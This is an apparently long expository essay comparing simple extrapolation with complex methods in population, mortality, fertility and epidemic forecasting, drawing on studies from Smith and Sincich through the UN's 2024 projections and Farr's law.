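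However, the twenty-year column exaggerates the gap between exponential extrapolation and the Census Bureau, because it includes exponential forecasts made in 1955 for 1975, which missed by 22.8%, while the Bureau's 1955 projections ended in 1970. All three methods have twenty-year forecasts starting around 1965 and 1970, and the errors for those are 10.9% for linear extrapolation, 12.4% for the Census Bureau and 12.9% for exponential extrapolation.

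Smith and Sincich also ran a statistical test on each of the 17 combinations of launch and target year. Only two showed a significant difference between methods, and in both a Census Bureau series did worse than a rival. Since they used a 10% significance level, one or two such results would be unsurprising even if all eight methods were equally good. The test was not very sensitive, though, because it treated each method's errors as a separate sample even though they all came from the same states. A test that compared the methods state by state would have been more likely to detect small differences.

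The extrapolations also benefited somewhat from hindsight. For launch years between censuses, Smith and Sincich started from population estimates that the Census Bureau published after the following census, while forecasters at the time had only rougher figures. Both significant results come from one such year, 1975. But launches from census years gave similar results. Ten years after the 1970 launch, the error was 8.3% for linear extrapolation and 8.6% and 9.1% for the Census Bureau's two series. Ten years after the 1980 launch, the errors were 6.1% and 6.5%.

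Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, removed this advantage by basing the extrapolations only on estimates available when state demographers made their projections. He compared the two about five years ahead for 700 counties in ten states. An average of five simple extrapolations missed by 3.4%, and the demographers' cohort-component projections missed by 3.5%. The extrapolations were closer in Pennsylvania (2.2% against 3.3%), and the demographers were closer in Washington (2.9% against 4.0%) and Arizona (5.5% against 7.5%).

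Smith concludes from this literature that complex methods have been no more accurate than simple ones at forecasting total population. He points out that few demographers have claimed that simple methods are more accurate. A simple method is useful even if it is only equally accurate, because it takes much less work. A demographer can look up a county's total population in minutes, but collecting and cleaning its birth, death and migration rates by age is slow.

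### Keyfitz's contrary result

Smith found one study that favoured the complex method, by Keyfitz in 1981. It compared the UN's cohort-component projections for countries, published in the late 1950s, with exponential extrapolations of each country's growth from 1950 to 1955. The UN projections had smaller errors. According to *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models*, Keyfitz judged them far more accurate, and drew the comparison from a collection of 1,100 projections for many countries.

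There is good reason to expect this result, because death rates were falling in much of the world in the 1950s, which made past growth a poor guide to future growth. Demographers can allow for that change if they project deaths separately, but not if they fit an exponential curve to past totals.

Keyfitz also tried replacing each country's actual growth rate for 1950–55 with the rate projected for 1955–60, and extending that rate exponentially. Smith reports that much of the UN's advantage then disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to have come more from a better estimate of growth in the next few years than from following age groups after that. The mechanism may still deserve some credit, since separating births from deaths could have improved that estimate.

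Smith objects that Keyfitz tested only one simple method, from one launch year, with a base period of five years. In a 1990 study, Smith and Sincich had found that long-range forecasts have larger errors with five-year base periods than with ten- or twenty-year ones, especially for the exponential method and for fast-growing places.

The results for American states support his point about the launch year. For fifteen-year forecasts launched in 1955, Smith and Sincich found an error of 15.1% for exponential extrapolation, 8.0% for linear extrapolation, and 6.8% to 7.8% for the Census Bureau's four series. A test of exponential extrapolation alone from 1955 would therefore have supported Keyfitz. For fifteen-year forecasts launched in 1970, however, the error was 10.4% for exponential extrapolation, and 11.4% and 11.8% for the Census Bureau's two series. Keyfitz's study is better evidence against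 extending a short burst of growth exponentially than against extrapolation in general.

### Fast growth and short base periods

Exponential extrapolation can greatly overestimate the future population of a place that has just grown quickly. Suppose a county grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people in ten years. Linear extrapolation adds 2,000 people every decade and gives 9,000 after another thirty years. Exponential extrapolation triples the population every decade and gives 81,000.

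Rayer measured this effect in 2,482 US counties, using censuses from 1900 to 2000. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors for forecasts thirty years ahead, with target years from 1960 to 2000.

| Base period | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32.8 | 4,488.7 |
| 20 years | 30.6 | 57.7 |
| 30 years | 31.0 | 70.7 |

The figure of 4,488.7% came from a few counties with runaway forecasts. The length of the base period made little difference to linear extrapolation, or to the exponential method over ten-year horizons. At that horizon, with a ten-year base, the exponential error was 11.0% and the linear error was 10.5%. Rayer did not test base periods shorter than ten years. He found that averaging the forecasts from all three base periods usually reduced the error slightly. For linear extrapolation over twenty years, the averaged forecast had an error of 18.8%, compared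 with 19.4% for the best single base period.

The bias of an extrapolation depends on how fast the place has been growing. Rayer grouped the counties by their past growth and made twenty-year forecasts from a twenty-year base period. In counties that had grown by more than 30% a decade, the exponential forecasts were 99% too high on average and the linear ones 5% too high. But in counties that had lost more than 15% of their people each decade, the exponential method had the smaller error, 29% against 49% for the linear method. The exponential method assumes a constant percentage loss, so it subtracts fewer people as the county shrinks, while the linear method keeps subtracting the same number and can eventually forecast a population below zero. Both methods underestimated the shrinking counties and overestimated the fast-growing ones, because extreme growth and decline tended to moderate.

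Rayer used these patterns to choose a method for each county. He applied exponential extrapolation to shrinking counties and linear extrapolation to those with little or moderate growth. For fast-growing counties, he assumed a constant share of the national population. This combination had a twenty-year error of 18.2%, compared with 19.7% for linear extrapolation alone. He chose the rules after seeing how each method had done on the same counties, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

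### Why the extra detail did not help

The American projections of the 1930s failed mainly because they assumed the wrong fertility rate. Smith and Sincich argue that birth, death and migration rates are as hard to forecast as the total population. For states and counties, migration is the most volatile of the three and accounts for most of the difference between fast- and slow-growing places.

A hypothetical state of one million people gains 15,000 a year, 5,000 from births exceeding deaths and 10,000 from migration. Migration then drops to 5,000 a year. Ten years later the state has 1.10 million people, but linear extrapolation gives 1.15 million. A demographer who forecasts births and deaths perfectly, but expects migration to continue at its old level, also gets 1.15 million (ignoring the migrants' children). Both forecasts rely on the same wrong assumption about migration, but only the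 demographer makes it explicit.

The Census Bureau usually published several series of state forecasts, with different assumptions about fertility and migration. The choice among them made little difference to average accuracy. Fifteen years after the 1955 launch, the four series had errors between 6.8% and 7.8%. A different assumption could change the forecast for one state a good deal, but gains in accuracy for some states offset losses for others. Even a user who knew in advance which series would do best would not have consistently beaten the simple methods. Smith and Sincich infer that forecasts of the component rates would have to improve a great deal before forecasts of total population improved noticeably.

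They also doubted that better statistical methods for forecasting birth, death and migration rates would help. Those methods would still extrapolate past trends in the rates, and those trends are closely related to the past trends in total population that a simple method already uses.

Models that link migration to jobs have a similar weakness. Their forecasts depend on future employment, which may be no easier to predict than migration. The relationship between jobs and migration can also change. Smith reports that a 1984 study by Murdock and colleagues of counties in North Dakota and Texas found nearly identical accuracy for an economic model and a cohort-component model from 1970 to 1980. Smith and Sincich could not test a large causal model with many equations because nobody had published state-by-state forecasts from one. They doubted that such a model would do better, but their study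 does not rule it out.

The Census Bureau's state projections did not clearly improve with experience either. Their ten-year errors were 5.3% to 5.9% for projections launched in 1955 and 6.5% for those launched in 1980. Keyfitz wrote of the whole field in 1982 that major advances in social theory had not brought corresponding improvements in forecasting.

Much of the error depended on when demographers made the forecast. Stoto studied 21 errors in the Census Bureau's national projections made between 1945 and 1970. The year of the projection accounted for more than 95% of the variation among them, since forecasters missed both the baby boom and its end. Rayer found the same pattern in extrapolations for counties. His ten-year forecasts from 1970 and 1990 were too low and those from 1980 too high, however long the base period. When population trends change, forecasts by different methods tend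 to miss in the same direction, so switching methods offers little protection.

### Forecasting age groups

A school district needs a forecast of how many children it will have, which a line fitted to the total population cannot provide. The cohort-component method can, and it is most reliable for people already born. Smith and Tayman (2003), in *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age*, give the errors in the Census Bureau's 1962 projections for 1980. The projected number of children under five was 84% too high and the number aged 5–14 was 44% too high, because birth rates had fallen. But no projection for an age group between 15 and 64, nearly all of whom had been born by 1962, was off by more than 3.3%. The 11% error in the total does not show how much accuracy varied by age.

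Migration weakens this advantage for smaller areas. In the Bureau's state projections from 1980 to 1990, the mean absolute error was 14.9% for children under five and 10.1% for people aged 25–34, who move often, but only 3.2% for people aged 55–64.

In 1995, Long compared the Census Bureau's cohort-component projections with simple exponential growth over horizons of five to twenty years. Smith reports that Long found no consistent difference in accuracy for total population. For the United States as a whole, exponential growth was more accurate in a large majority of the comparisons. But the cohort-component method was much more accurate for people aged 15–19 and 60–64, and Long concluded that it was better for forecasting age groups.

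Smith thought Long had chosen a poor simple method. Long had extrapolated each age group's growth from the single year before the forecast began. This ignores ageing, even though the number of 15- to 19-year-olds in five years depends mainly on how many 10- to 14-year-olds there are today.

Smith proposed testing a short-cut that Hamilton and Perry had published in 1962. It requires only the age tables from two censuses, ten years apart, and works as follows:

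1. Divide the number of people in an age group at the second census by the number who were ten years younger at the first. If there were 20,000 people aged 10–14 in 1980 and 22,000 aged 20–24 in 1990, the ratio is 1.1.
2. Multiply each age group at the second census by its ratio. If there were 18,000 people aged 10–14 in 1990, the forecast for ages 20–24 in 2000 is 19,800.
3. Estimate the children under ten, who were not yet born at the second census, from the number of women of childbearing age and the ratio of children to women at that census.

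The ratio of 1.1 combines the effects of deaths and migration. The Hamilton-Perry method therefore keeps the best-understood part of the mechanism, that everyone ages ten years in a decade, and extrapolates the rest.

Smith and Tayman tested it for American states and Florida counties. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, averaged over eight age groups. The dates are for the Hamilton-Perry forecasts.

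| Places and years | Full cohort-component method | Hamilton-Perry |
|---|---|---|
| States, 1980 to 1990 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| States, 1980 to 2000 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| States, 1990 to 2000 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Florida counties, 1980 to 1990 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Florida counties, 1980 to 2000 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| Florida counties, 1990 to 2000 | 10.9 | 9.5 |

The short-cut did about as well as the full method. The full method had a smaller error in the third row and very slightly smaller errors in the fourth and fifth, but in all three it also started a few years later, from more recent population estimates.

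Constant growth ratios tend to give totals that are too high, so Smith and Tayman scaled the age groups in the Hamilton-Perry forecasts to match totals from simple extrapolation. Without this step the errors were generally larger, especially for counties. The full projections for Florida counties also used extrapolated totals, so the last three rows mostly compare how well the methods divided a population by age.

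These results partly support both Long and Smith. A forecaster of age groups does need to represent ageing, as Long's comparison suggests, but often does not need separate rates for births, deaths and migration. Some questions still require the full method, which uses those rates. For example, a planner cannot work out from a ratio of 1.1 what would happen if fertility fell by a fifth.

### Longer horizons and margins of error

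Almost all of these tests covered horizons of five to twenty years, and Smith limits his conclusion to that range. Rayer makes one 25-year comparison, using forecasts of state populations in 2000. Two averages of simple extrapolations missed by 7.2% and 7.8%, compared with 8.8% and 10.1% for two Census Bureau series. Since all four forecasts share one target year, this is weak evidence about longer horizons.

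Average errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon for every kind of method that Smith and Sincich tested. Keyfitz wrote in 1981 that demographers could no more be blamed for missing the population twenty years ahead than geologists for failing to announce an earthquake that far ahead (quoted in Lutz and Goldstein, 2004, *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*). But he held demographers responsible for warning the public how large their errors were likely to be.

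Stoto used the errors of past projections to estimate how far new ones might miss. Starting from the Census Bureau's projections of the late 1970s, he estimated a two-in-three chance that the United States would have between 241 and 280 million people in 2000, and a 95% chance of between 224 and 302 million. The Bureau's own low and high projections were close to the narrower range, so a reader who took them as outer limits would have been overconfident. Stoto called his ranges optimistic because he had based their width mainly on errors for developed regions as a whole, and errors for the United States alone would have made them nearly twice as wide. The 2000 census counted 281.4 million people, just above the narrower range and well inside the wider one.

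## Long-range population forecasts since 2000

Stoto based his margins of error on how far earlier projections had missed. Demographers now more often calculate them from statistical models of birth and death rates. Modern long-range projections still use the cohort-component method to age each group forward, but they take the future rates and the uncertainty around them from fitted curves. The best-known of these forecasts run to 2100, and their population figures for that year differ by more than a billion.

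### Death rates on a straight line

In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published a mortality model that became the dominant one in both research and practice, according to Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*. It sums up each year's death rates in a single number:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + ε(x,t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the base period. The time index k(t) rises and falls with overall mortality, b(x) measures how strongly the logarithm of the death rate at age x responds to k(t), and ε(x,t) is the residual. A demographer estimates a, b and k from past death rates, keeps a and b fixed, and forecasts only k.

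The index has usually fallen along a nearly straight line. Its path is "almost invariably linear", according to Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), in *Thirty years on*, a review of the method. Forecasters therefore tend to treat it as a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t − 1) + d + a random change

The drift d is the average yearly change in k over the base period, so the central forecast of k is a straight line. Simulating the random changes many times gives a range around that line. Suppose k falls by 1 a year, and b is 0.02 at age 70 and 0.01 at age 90. The death rate at 70 then falls by about 2% a year, from 20 per thousand to 11 per thousand after thirty years. At 90 it falls by about 1% a year, from 150 per thousand to 111.

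The model contains no diseases or treatments, so this part of a population forecast is curve-fitting. The result also depends on the base period. The drift is the average yearly change in the index, which is the total change divided by the number of years, so only the first and last values affect it.

Girosi and King prove that the forecast death rates eventually form an unrealistic pattern by age, because the rate at each age keeps falling at its own pace indefinitely. For example, suppose the death rate is 60% higher at age 75 than at age 70, but falls by 2% a year at 75 and by 1% a year at 70. After about 47 years, the model would forecast a lower death rate at 75 than at 70. Short-term forecasts may not need the shared index. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* describes a 1997 test by Bell in which a separate random walk with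 drift for each age gave better short-term forecasts than rival methods.

Extrapolating a straight line works poorly where mortality has been unstable. *Advances in mortality forecasting* summarizes work by Fazle Rabbi and Mazzuco, who tried seven variants of the method on nine countries in Central and Eastern Europe. For Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, all but one variant forecast a life expectancy below the current level.

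### The UN's fertility curve

In most countries, fertility has stayed high, then fallen quickly, then fallen more slowly as families became small. The United Nations (UN) adopted a model of this pattern in its 2010 projections. The model uses the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life.

The model makes the speed of the decline depend on how high fertility still is. In simplified notation,

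yearly fall = D × [1/(1 + e^(−a(f − L))) − 1/(1 + e^(−b(f − H)))]

where f is the current fertility rate and D the fastest possible fall. The decline speeds up around the high level H and slows down around the low level L, and a and b determine how abruptly. The bracket is one logistic curve minus another, so demographers call the function double-logistic. With D = 0.15, H = 6, L = 2.5 and both a and b equal to 3, it gives these values:

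| Children per woman | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in one year | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Pearl and Reed had to estimate where the American population would level off before its growth had begun to slow, and the UN faces the same problem with countries whose fertility has only just begun to fall. It uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that the fertility curves of different countries resemble one another. Where a country's own data provide little information about the later stages, the estimate relies mostly on countries that have already passed through them. The UN then simulates thousands of possible fertility paths for each country and uses the cohort-component method to turn them into population projections. Its main projection is the median of the results, and its probability of a peak before 2100 is the share of simulations in which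 population peaks by then.

A different equation takes over once fertility has bottomed out:

f(t + 1) = μ + ρ(f(t) − μ) + a random change

This pulls fertility towards a long-term level μ, and ρ, which is below 1, determines how slowly. If μ is 1.6 and ρ is 0.95, a country with 1.2 children per woman should reach about 1.36 ten years later. The model therefore assumes the recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) explains that the modellers first estimated this phase from 21 countries where fertility had risen again, 19 of them in Europe. In its 2024 projections, the UN expects countries whose populations have already peaked to return to an average of 1.4 children per woman by 2100.

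### Three forecasts for 2100

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a University of Washington research centre that also built a prominent early COVID-19 model, instead forecast fertility from women's schooling and the share of women wanting contraception who have it. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues extrapolated both and calculated fertility from the results. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna divides the population by education as well as by age and sex, and asks panels of demographers what level fertility will reach in the long run.

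| | UN (2024) | Wittgenstein Centre (2023) | IHME (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of future fertility | Past declines and recoveries | Expert judgement, by level of education | Schooling and contraception |
| Children per woman around 2100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Peak population | 10.3 billion in 2084 | About 10.1 billion around 2080 | 9.7 billion in 2064 |
| Population in 2100 | 10.2 billion | 9.9 billion | 8.8 billion |

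For the end of the century, the Wittgenstein Centre and IHME forecast nearly the same fertility but populations that differ by 1.1 billion. The timing of the fertility decline evidently matters too. Fertility falls sooner in IHME's forecast, so there are fewer children in the middle of the century and fewer parents later.

The UN and IHME differ mainly in what they expect after a country's fertility has fallen. The UN's equation has very low fertility rise again, while IHME's keeps fertility low as long as schooling and access to contraception stay high. IHME's 2024 update added child mortality and population density as inputs and lowered its forecast of world fertility in 2100 to 1.59 births per woman.

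Education can change average fertility even if women at each level of schooling keep having the same number of children. Suppose women with secondary schooling have three children and other women have five. If the share with secondary schooling rises from 30% to 60%, the average falls from 4.4 to 3.8. In African survey data, *Forecasting Africa’s fertility decline by female education groups* finds that women at every level of education also have fewer children where the women around them have more schooling.

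This gives IHME's forecast a causal explanation that the UN's curve lacks, but it requires forecasting schooling and contraception over eighty years. In the 2020 paper, the model projected a world population of 8.8 billion in 2100, but only 6.3 billion if every country met the UN's development targets for both. Models that forecast migration from jobs have the same weakness, because they need forecasts of jobs. Ciganda and colleagues cite critics of IHME's early projections who also questioned its data on current fertility and its treatment of countries where fertility is already low.

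### Past projections against outcomes

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the target years of some earlier UN projections have passed. In 1973 the UN projected a population of 6.49 billion for 2000. In 2005 it estimated the 2000 population at 6.09 billion, and it has since raised that estimate to about 6.2 billion, so the projection was 5% or 6% too high. The UN's 1958 projection for 2000 was closer.

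In the 1973 projection, world fertility fell from 4.7 children per woman in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s. It actually fell from 4.9 to 2.8, a drop of 2.1 children instead of 1.4. Fertility started higher than the UN thought and then fell faster, so the two errors partly cancelled out. The error in population also looks larger when measured against growth, because the UN expected 3.2 billion more people between 1965 and 2000 and the increase was about 2.7 billion.

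Population forecasts for single countries have been less accurate than those for the world total. In 2000 the US National Research Council checked nine sets of projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau had made between 1972 and 1994. The mean absolute percentage error was 5% after five years, 9% after fifteen and 14% after twenty-five. For developed countries it grew only from 2% to between 4% and 5%. Some of the error came from estimates of the starting population, which were already off by about 5% in Africa and the Middle East.

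### Twenty ways to forecast births

The UN made those projections before it adopted its current fertility model. To judge newer methods without waiting decades, researchers run them using only data up to some past year and compare the forecasts with what happened afterward.

Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä ran the broadest such test in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* (2018). They forecast completed fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by age 40. If the women are 30 when the forecast begins, their births so far are known and the method forecasts the remaining ten years. The data covered 1,096 birth cohorts in 29 countries, mostly rich ones, with forecasts starting at ages 20 to 39.

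The naive baseline held the birth rate at each age constant at its latest level. Only four of the other nineteen methods consistently did better. The table shows absolute percentage errors for those four, the baseline and the lowest-ranked method.

| Method | Type | Median error | Mean error | 90% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myrskylä and colleagues | Simple extrapolation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
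| Schmertmann and colleagues | Bayesian | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| De Beer | Simple extrapolation | 1.0 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Ševčíková and colleagues | Bayesian | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Frozen rates | Baseline | 1.6 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Coale and Trussell | Curve fitted to births by age | 7.2 | 15.1 | 42.8 |

The top-ranked method extends the last five years' trend in birth rates at each age for another five years, then freezes the rates. *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility*, which uses this method, explains that when women are having children later, freezing the rates immediately underestimates how many more they will have, because birth rates at older ages are rising. Extending the trend for only five years prevents the runaway growth that Rayer found in exponential forecasts for counties.

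Both Bayesian methods use data from other countries, and the one by Ševčíková and colleagues builds on the UN's fertility model. That method was especially accurate for women under 25, who had most of their childbearing still ahead. The simple extrapolations did best for women over 30, with errors up to 40% smaller than those of frozen rates, but had little or no advantage for women under 25. Forecasters therefore have more reason to use other countries' data when they look further ahead.

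Curves fitted to the typical age pattern of births did worst as a group. They describe the shape of one generation's childbearing but do not use recent trends or data from other countries. Their poor results are not evidence against curve-fitting in general, since all the leading methods also extrapolate from past birth rates.

Myrskylä co-wrote the comparison and had devised the method that ranked first, though the researchers published their code and the method did not lead on every measure. They also compared only the best-performing variant of each method, out of 162 variants in all. This probably favored the other methods over frozen rates, a method with little to adjust. In a repeat of the test on UN data for 201 countries, complex methods again had no consistent advantage over simple extrapolation.

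Even the best methods missed sudden changes. They made large errors in eastern Germany, where births collapsed after reunification in 1990, and in Algeria, where fertility fell from more than eight children per woman to two between the 1970s and the 2000s. Only eight of the twenty methods gave ranges, and six of those gave ranges that were much too narrow. The study does not cover long-range forecasts, in which most of the mothers are not yet born when the forecast is made.

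### Does fertility recover?

Ciganda and colleagues tested the UN's model more directly. They trained a small neural network on fertility data from 230 countries and territories. They gave it no theory of why fertility changes and no long-term level for fertility to return to. The network used twelve years of a country's fertility data to forecast the next fifteen. They compared its forecasts with those of the UN's model and three simpler methods in 144 places, with forecasts starting in 1995, 2000 and 2006.

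The median error across places was 8.4% for the network and 9.0% for the UN's model, a difference that could be due to chance. (These are symmetric percentage errors, which divide the gap between forecast and outcome by the average of the two.) A regression using only current fertility and its last three annual changes did as well as the network, at 8.3%. Extending each country's own recent trend did worst, at 12.6%. As in the test by Bohk-Ewald and colleagues, other countries' experience was useful, but a forecaster could use it without the UN's theory of phases.

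The UN's model did worse than the network where fertility was already below 1.5. Its forecasts for these places were too high by 0.08 children per woman on average and by 0.12 in the last five years. Actual fertility tended to rise when it was below about 1.5 and fall when it was above, but in the UN's model the dividing line was 1.66. The model's assumption that low fertility would recover was sometimes right. In Romania, fertility rose strongly after 2006, and the UN's forecasts were closer to the actual figures than the network's.

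Many recoveries in fertility have not lasted. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point in 40 of them, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Part of the rise around 2000, like part of the baby boom, came from a change in the timing of births, as women postponed them less.

The leading models (the UN's model, the network and the regression) all predicted that South Korea's fertility would rise from its 2006 level of 1.13 children per woman. It fell to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly to 0.75 in 2024. Fertility also fell in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, the other places that started below 1.2. Few places had ever had such low rates, so there was little relevant data to fit the models to.

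The errors went the other way in countries with more than 2.1 children per woman. All the leading models forecast a faster decline in fertility there than occurred, by about 0.1 child per woman. A forecaster who responded to the error for South Korea by lowering every country's fertility forecast would have made the forecasts for these countries worse.

For 130 countries and territories, Ciganda and colleagues also compared the network's forecasts for 2038 with those of the UN and IHME:

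| | 2023 | UN | Network | IHME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fertility | 1.98 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Places below 1.5 | 44 | 42 | 58 | 57 |
| Places below 1.3 | 19 | 11 | 12 | 24 |

If the network is right, very low fertility will spread to more countries, as IHME expects, but rates will not fall as low as it forecasts. By the late 2030s, birth data should show which forecast was closest, long before anyone can check the totals for 2100.

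### Births since the 2024 projections

The UN has already lowered its forecast of the 2100 population by 700 million over a decade, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier. New evidence should change a probability, but a change this large suggests that the earlier simulations gave too little weight to a rapid fall in fertility.

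Recent fertility has been lower still in several countries. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports 2025 rates of 1.01 children per woman in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico, compared with about 1.6 and 1.9 in the UN's 2024 projections. It also gives 0.87 for Thailand and 1.35 for Iran. IHME's model links low fertility to schooling and contraception, and older theories link it to wealth, but these countries are much poorer than South Korea or Japan.

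Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, between the UN's main projection of 6.2 and its low projection of 4.7. It also reports that China's population was 9.6 million below the UN's projection. Low births can explain only a small part of that gap, because 0.6 fewer births per thousand is about 800,000 children a year in a country of 1.4 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from different starting estimates.

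The figures in the Qazinform article come from Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*. They argue that world fertility is probably now below the level needed to replace each generation. They put this level at 2.20 children per woman, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries, and put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19. The UN's figure is 2.23. They acknowledge that such a small difference is within the error of measurement. But if current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, almost thirty years earlier than the UN forecasts.

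Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound in fertility, mainly from births that women have postponed. They see no economic force that would bring it back to replacement, and they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. They estimate that fertility in the average country falls by 0.062 children per woman each year. That pace can't last long, since it would take a rate of 2.2 to zero in about 35 years. The decline must slow at some point, but past data do not show at what level of fertility.

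Wood Mackenzie expected new UN projections in July 2026, but in October the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest, so the UN has not yet published a response to these figures. Forecasters often keep an assumption after the data have diverged from it, because they cannot tell a new trend from a temporary fluctuation. The political scientist William Ascher called this "assumption drag" in 1978.

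### What is already settled

Lower fertility takes decades to have its full effect on population size. The UN's low projection eventually assumes half a child fewer per woman than its main projection. For 2060, the low projection is about 8.9 billion people and the main one is 10.0 billion. By 2100, the gap grows from 1.1 billion to 3.2 billion (7.0 against 10.2), because the children who were not born would have had children of their own.

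Roughly a third of the people alive in 2050 will have been born after 2025, so even that year's total is uncertain. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives projections for 2050 ranging from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion. In 2100 everyone under 75 will have been born after 2025, and the total will depend largely on future fertility rates.

Population momentum makes a long period of few births in South Korea nearly certain, but the number of births could vary almost threefold. About 715,000 babies were born there in 1995 and 230,000 in 2023, so the number of women in their early thirties will be very small in the 2050s unless many immigrants arrive. The roughly 112,000 girls born in 2023 will have about 81,000 children if they average 0.72 each, and about 235,000 if they average 2.1, which is still only a third of the births in 1995.

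Forecasts of the number of old people stay reliable for much longer, because everyone who will be 65 or over in 2090 had been born by 2025. Their number depends only on survival and, within a country, on migration. Survival is still uncertain, however. The projections that the National Research Council checked were off by an average of 3.5 years on life expectancy after fifteen years, and those for rich countries usually underestimated the number of very old people.

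## Epidemic forecasts before COVID-19

An epidemic can rise and fall within a year, so a forecast of one can be checked much sooner than a population forecast, which may take decades. Curve-fitting began at about the same time in epidemiology and demography. In 1840, two years after Verhulst published the logistic equation, William Farr, a statistician at the General Register Office in London, described a regular pattern in deaths from smallpox.

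### Farr's law

Farr's law, as epidemiologists later called the pattern, uses two kinds of ratio. Dividing each count by the one before it gives a growth ratio, and dividing each growth ratio by the one before it gives a second ratio. Under the law, the second ratio stays constant. If it is below 1, growth slows, stops and then reverses. In this invented series it is one half:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
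|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 100 |
| Growth ratio | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In general, the count after t periods is

N(t) = N(0) × g^t × q^(t(t − 1)/2)

where N(0) is the first count, g the first growth ratio and q the second ratio. The logarithm of N(t) is a quadratic function of t, so when q is below 1 the counts follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Three counts are enough to calculate g and q, and with them the peak, the total and the end of the epidemic.

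After its peak, a bell curve falls by a growing fraction at each step. In the example, cases drop by half, then by three quarters, and would next drop by seven eighths. In an SIR model, the decline settles at a steady rate, which is about 14% a day in the example city with a reproduction number of 2. A bell curve therefore puts very few cases in the late stages of an epidemic.

Farr's best-known forecast, in February 1866, was for rinderpest, a cattle plague that had reached Britain the year before. New infections in successive four-week periods had risen from about 9,600 to 18,800, 33,800 and 47,200. The growth ratios were falling (1.96, 1.80 and 1.39), and so were the ratios between successive growth ratios (0.92 and 0.78). Farr assumed that each of these second ratios would be about 0.85 times the one before, which makes the curve fall faster than a bell curve.

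| Four weeks ending | Farr's forecast | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 1866 | 43,000 | 57,000 |
| 24 March | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| 21 April | 5,200 | 16,000 |
| 19 May | 500 | 15,000 |
| 16 June | 16 | 5,000 |

Farr correctly predicted that growth was about to end, while politicians were warning of a calamity. But there were about 121,000 cases over the twenty weeks he forecast, compared with his prediction of 71,000, and most of the proportional error was in the tail. Parliament also ordered the slaughter of infected cattle that February, which probably hastened the decline. Farr attributed the decline to the infectious matter losing strength as it passed from animal to animal, but he calculated the forecast from the case counts alone.

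### The end of AIDS by 1995

*A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* traces many later bell-curve models back to Farr. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, a former chief epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), applied Farr's law to AIDS. They used the yearly numbers of new American cases, which rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. A bell curve with a second ratio of 0.8647 fitted the six counts closely.

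Bregman and Langmuir's curve peaked in late 1988. It gave 21,978 new cases for that year, 18,363 for 1990 and 921 for 1995. They estimated that the epidemic would total around 200,000 cases, and expected a low level of new cases to continue afterwards.

The total number of reported AIDS cases passed 200,000 before the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995. CDC received more than 70,000 reports in 1995. CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, which added many cases, but the count had already passed the forecast total.

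AIDS usually develops years after infection with HIV, and the bell curve ignored this delay. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) describes how critics responded soon after the forecast was published, citing a survey from the late 1980s. The survey implied that the number of Americans already carrying HIV was about five times the total number of AIDS cases the curve predicted. Without effective treatment, roughly half of infected people developed AIDS within ten years. With a million people infected, that would mean about 500,000 cases even if nobody else caught the virus. As with population momentum, much of the later increase was already determined by people whom the forecaster's totals did not show.

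Epidemiologists were already using a method called back-calculation that did represent the delay. In simplified form,

AIDS cases in year t = sum over x of [infections in year t − x] × [share of infected people who develop AIDS after x years]

If 100,000 people caught HIV eight years ago and 7% of them develop AIDS in the eighth year, they contribute 7,000 cases this year. A modeller can work backwards from reported AIDS cases and incubation times to estimate past infections, then forecast the cases those infections will cause. The method is most useful for forecasts a few years ahead, because recent infections have produced few AIDS cases and so are hard to estimate.

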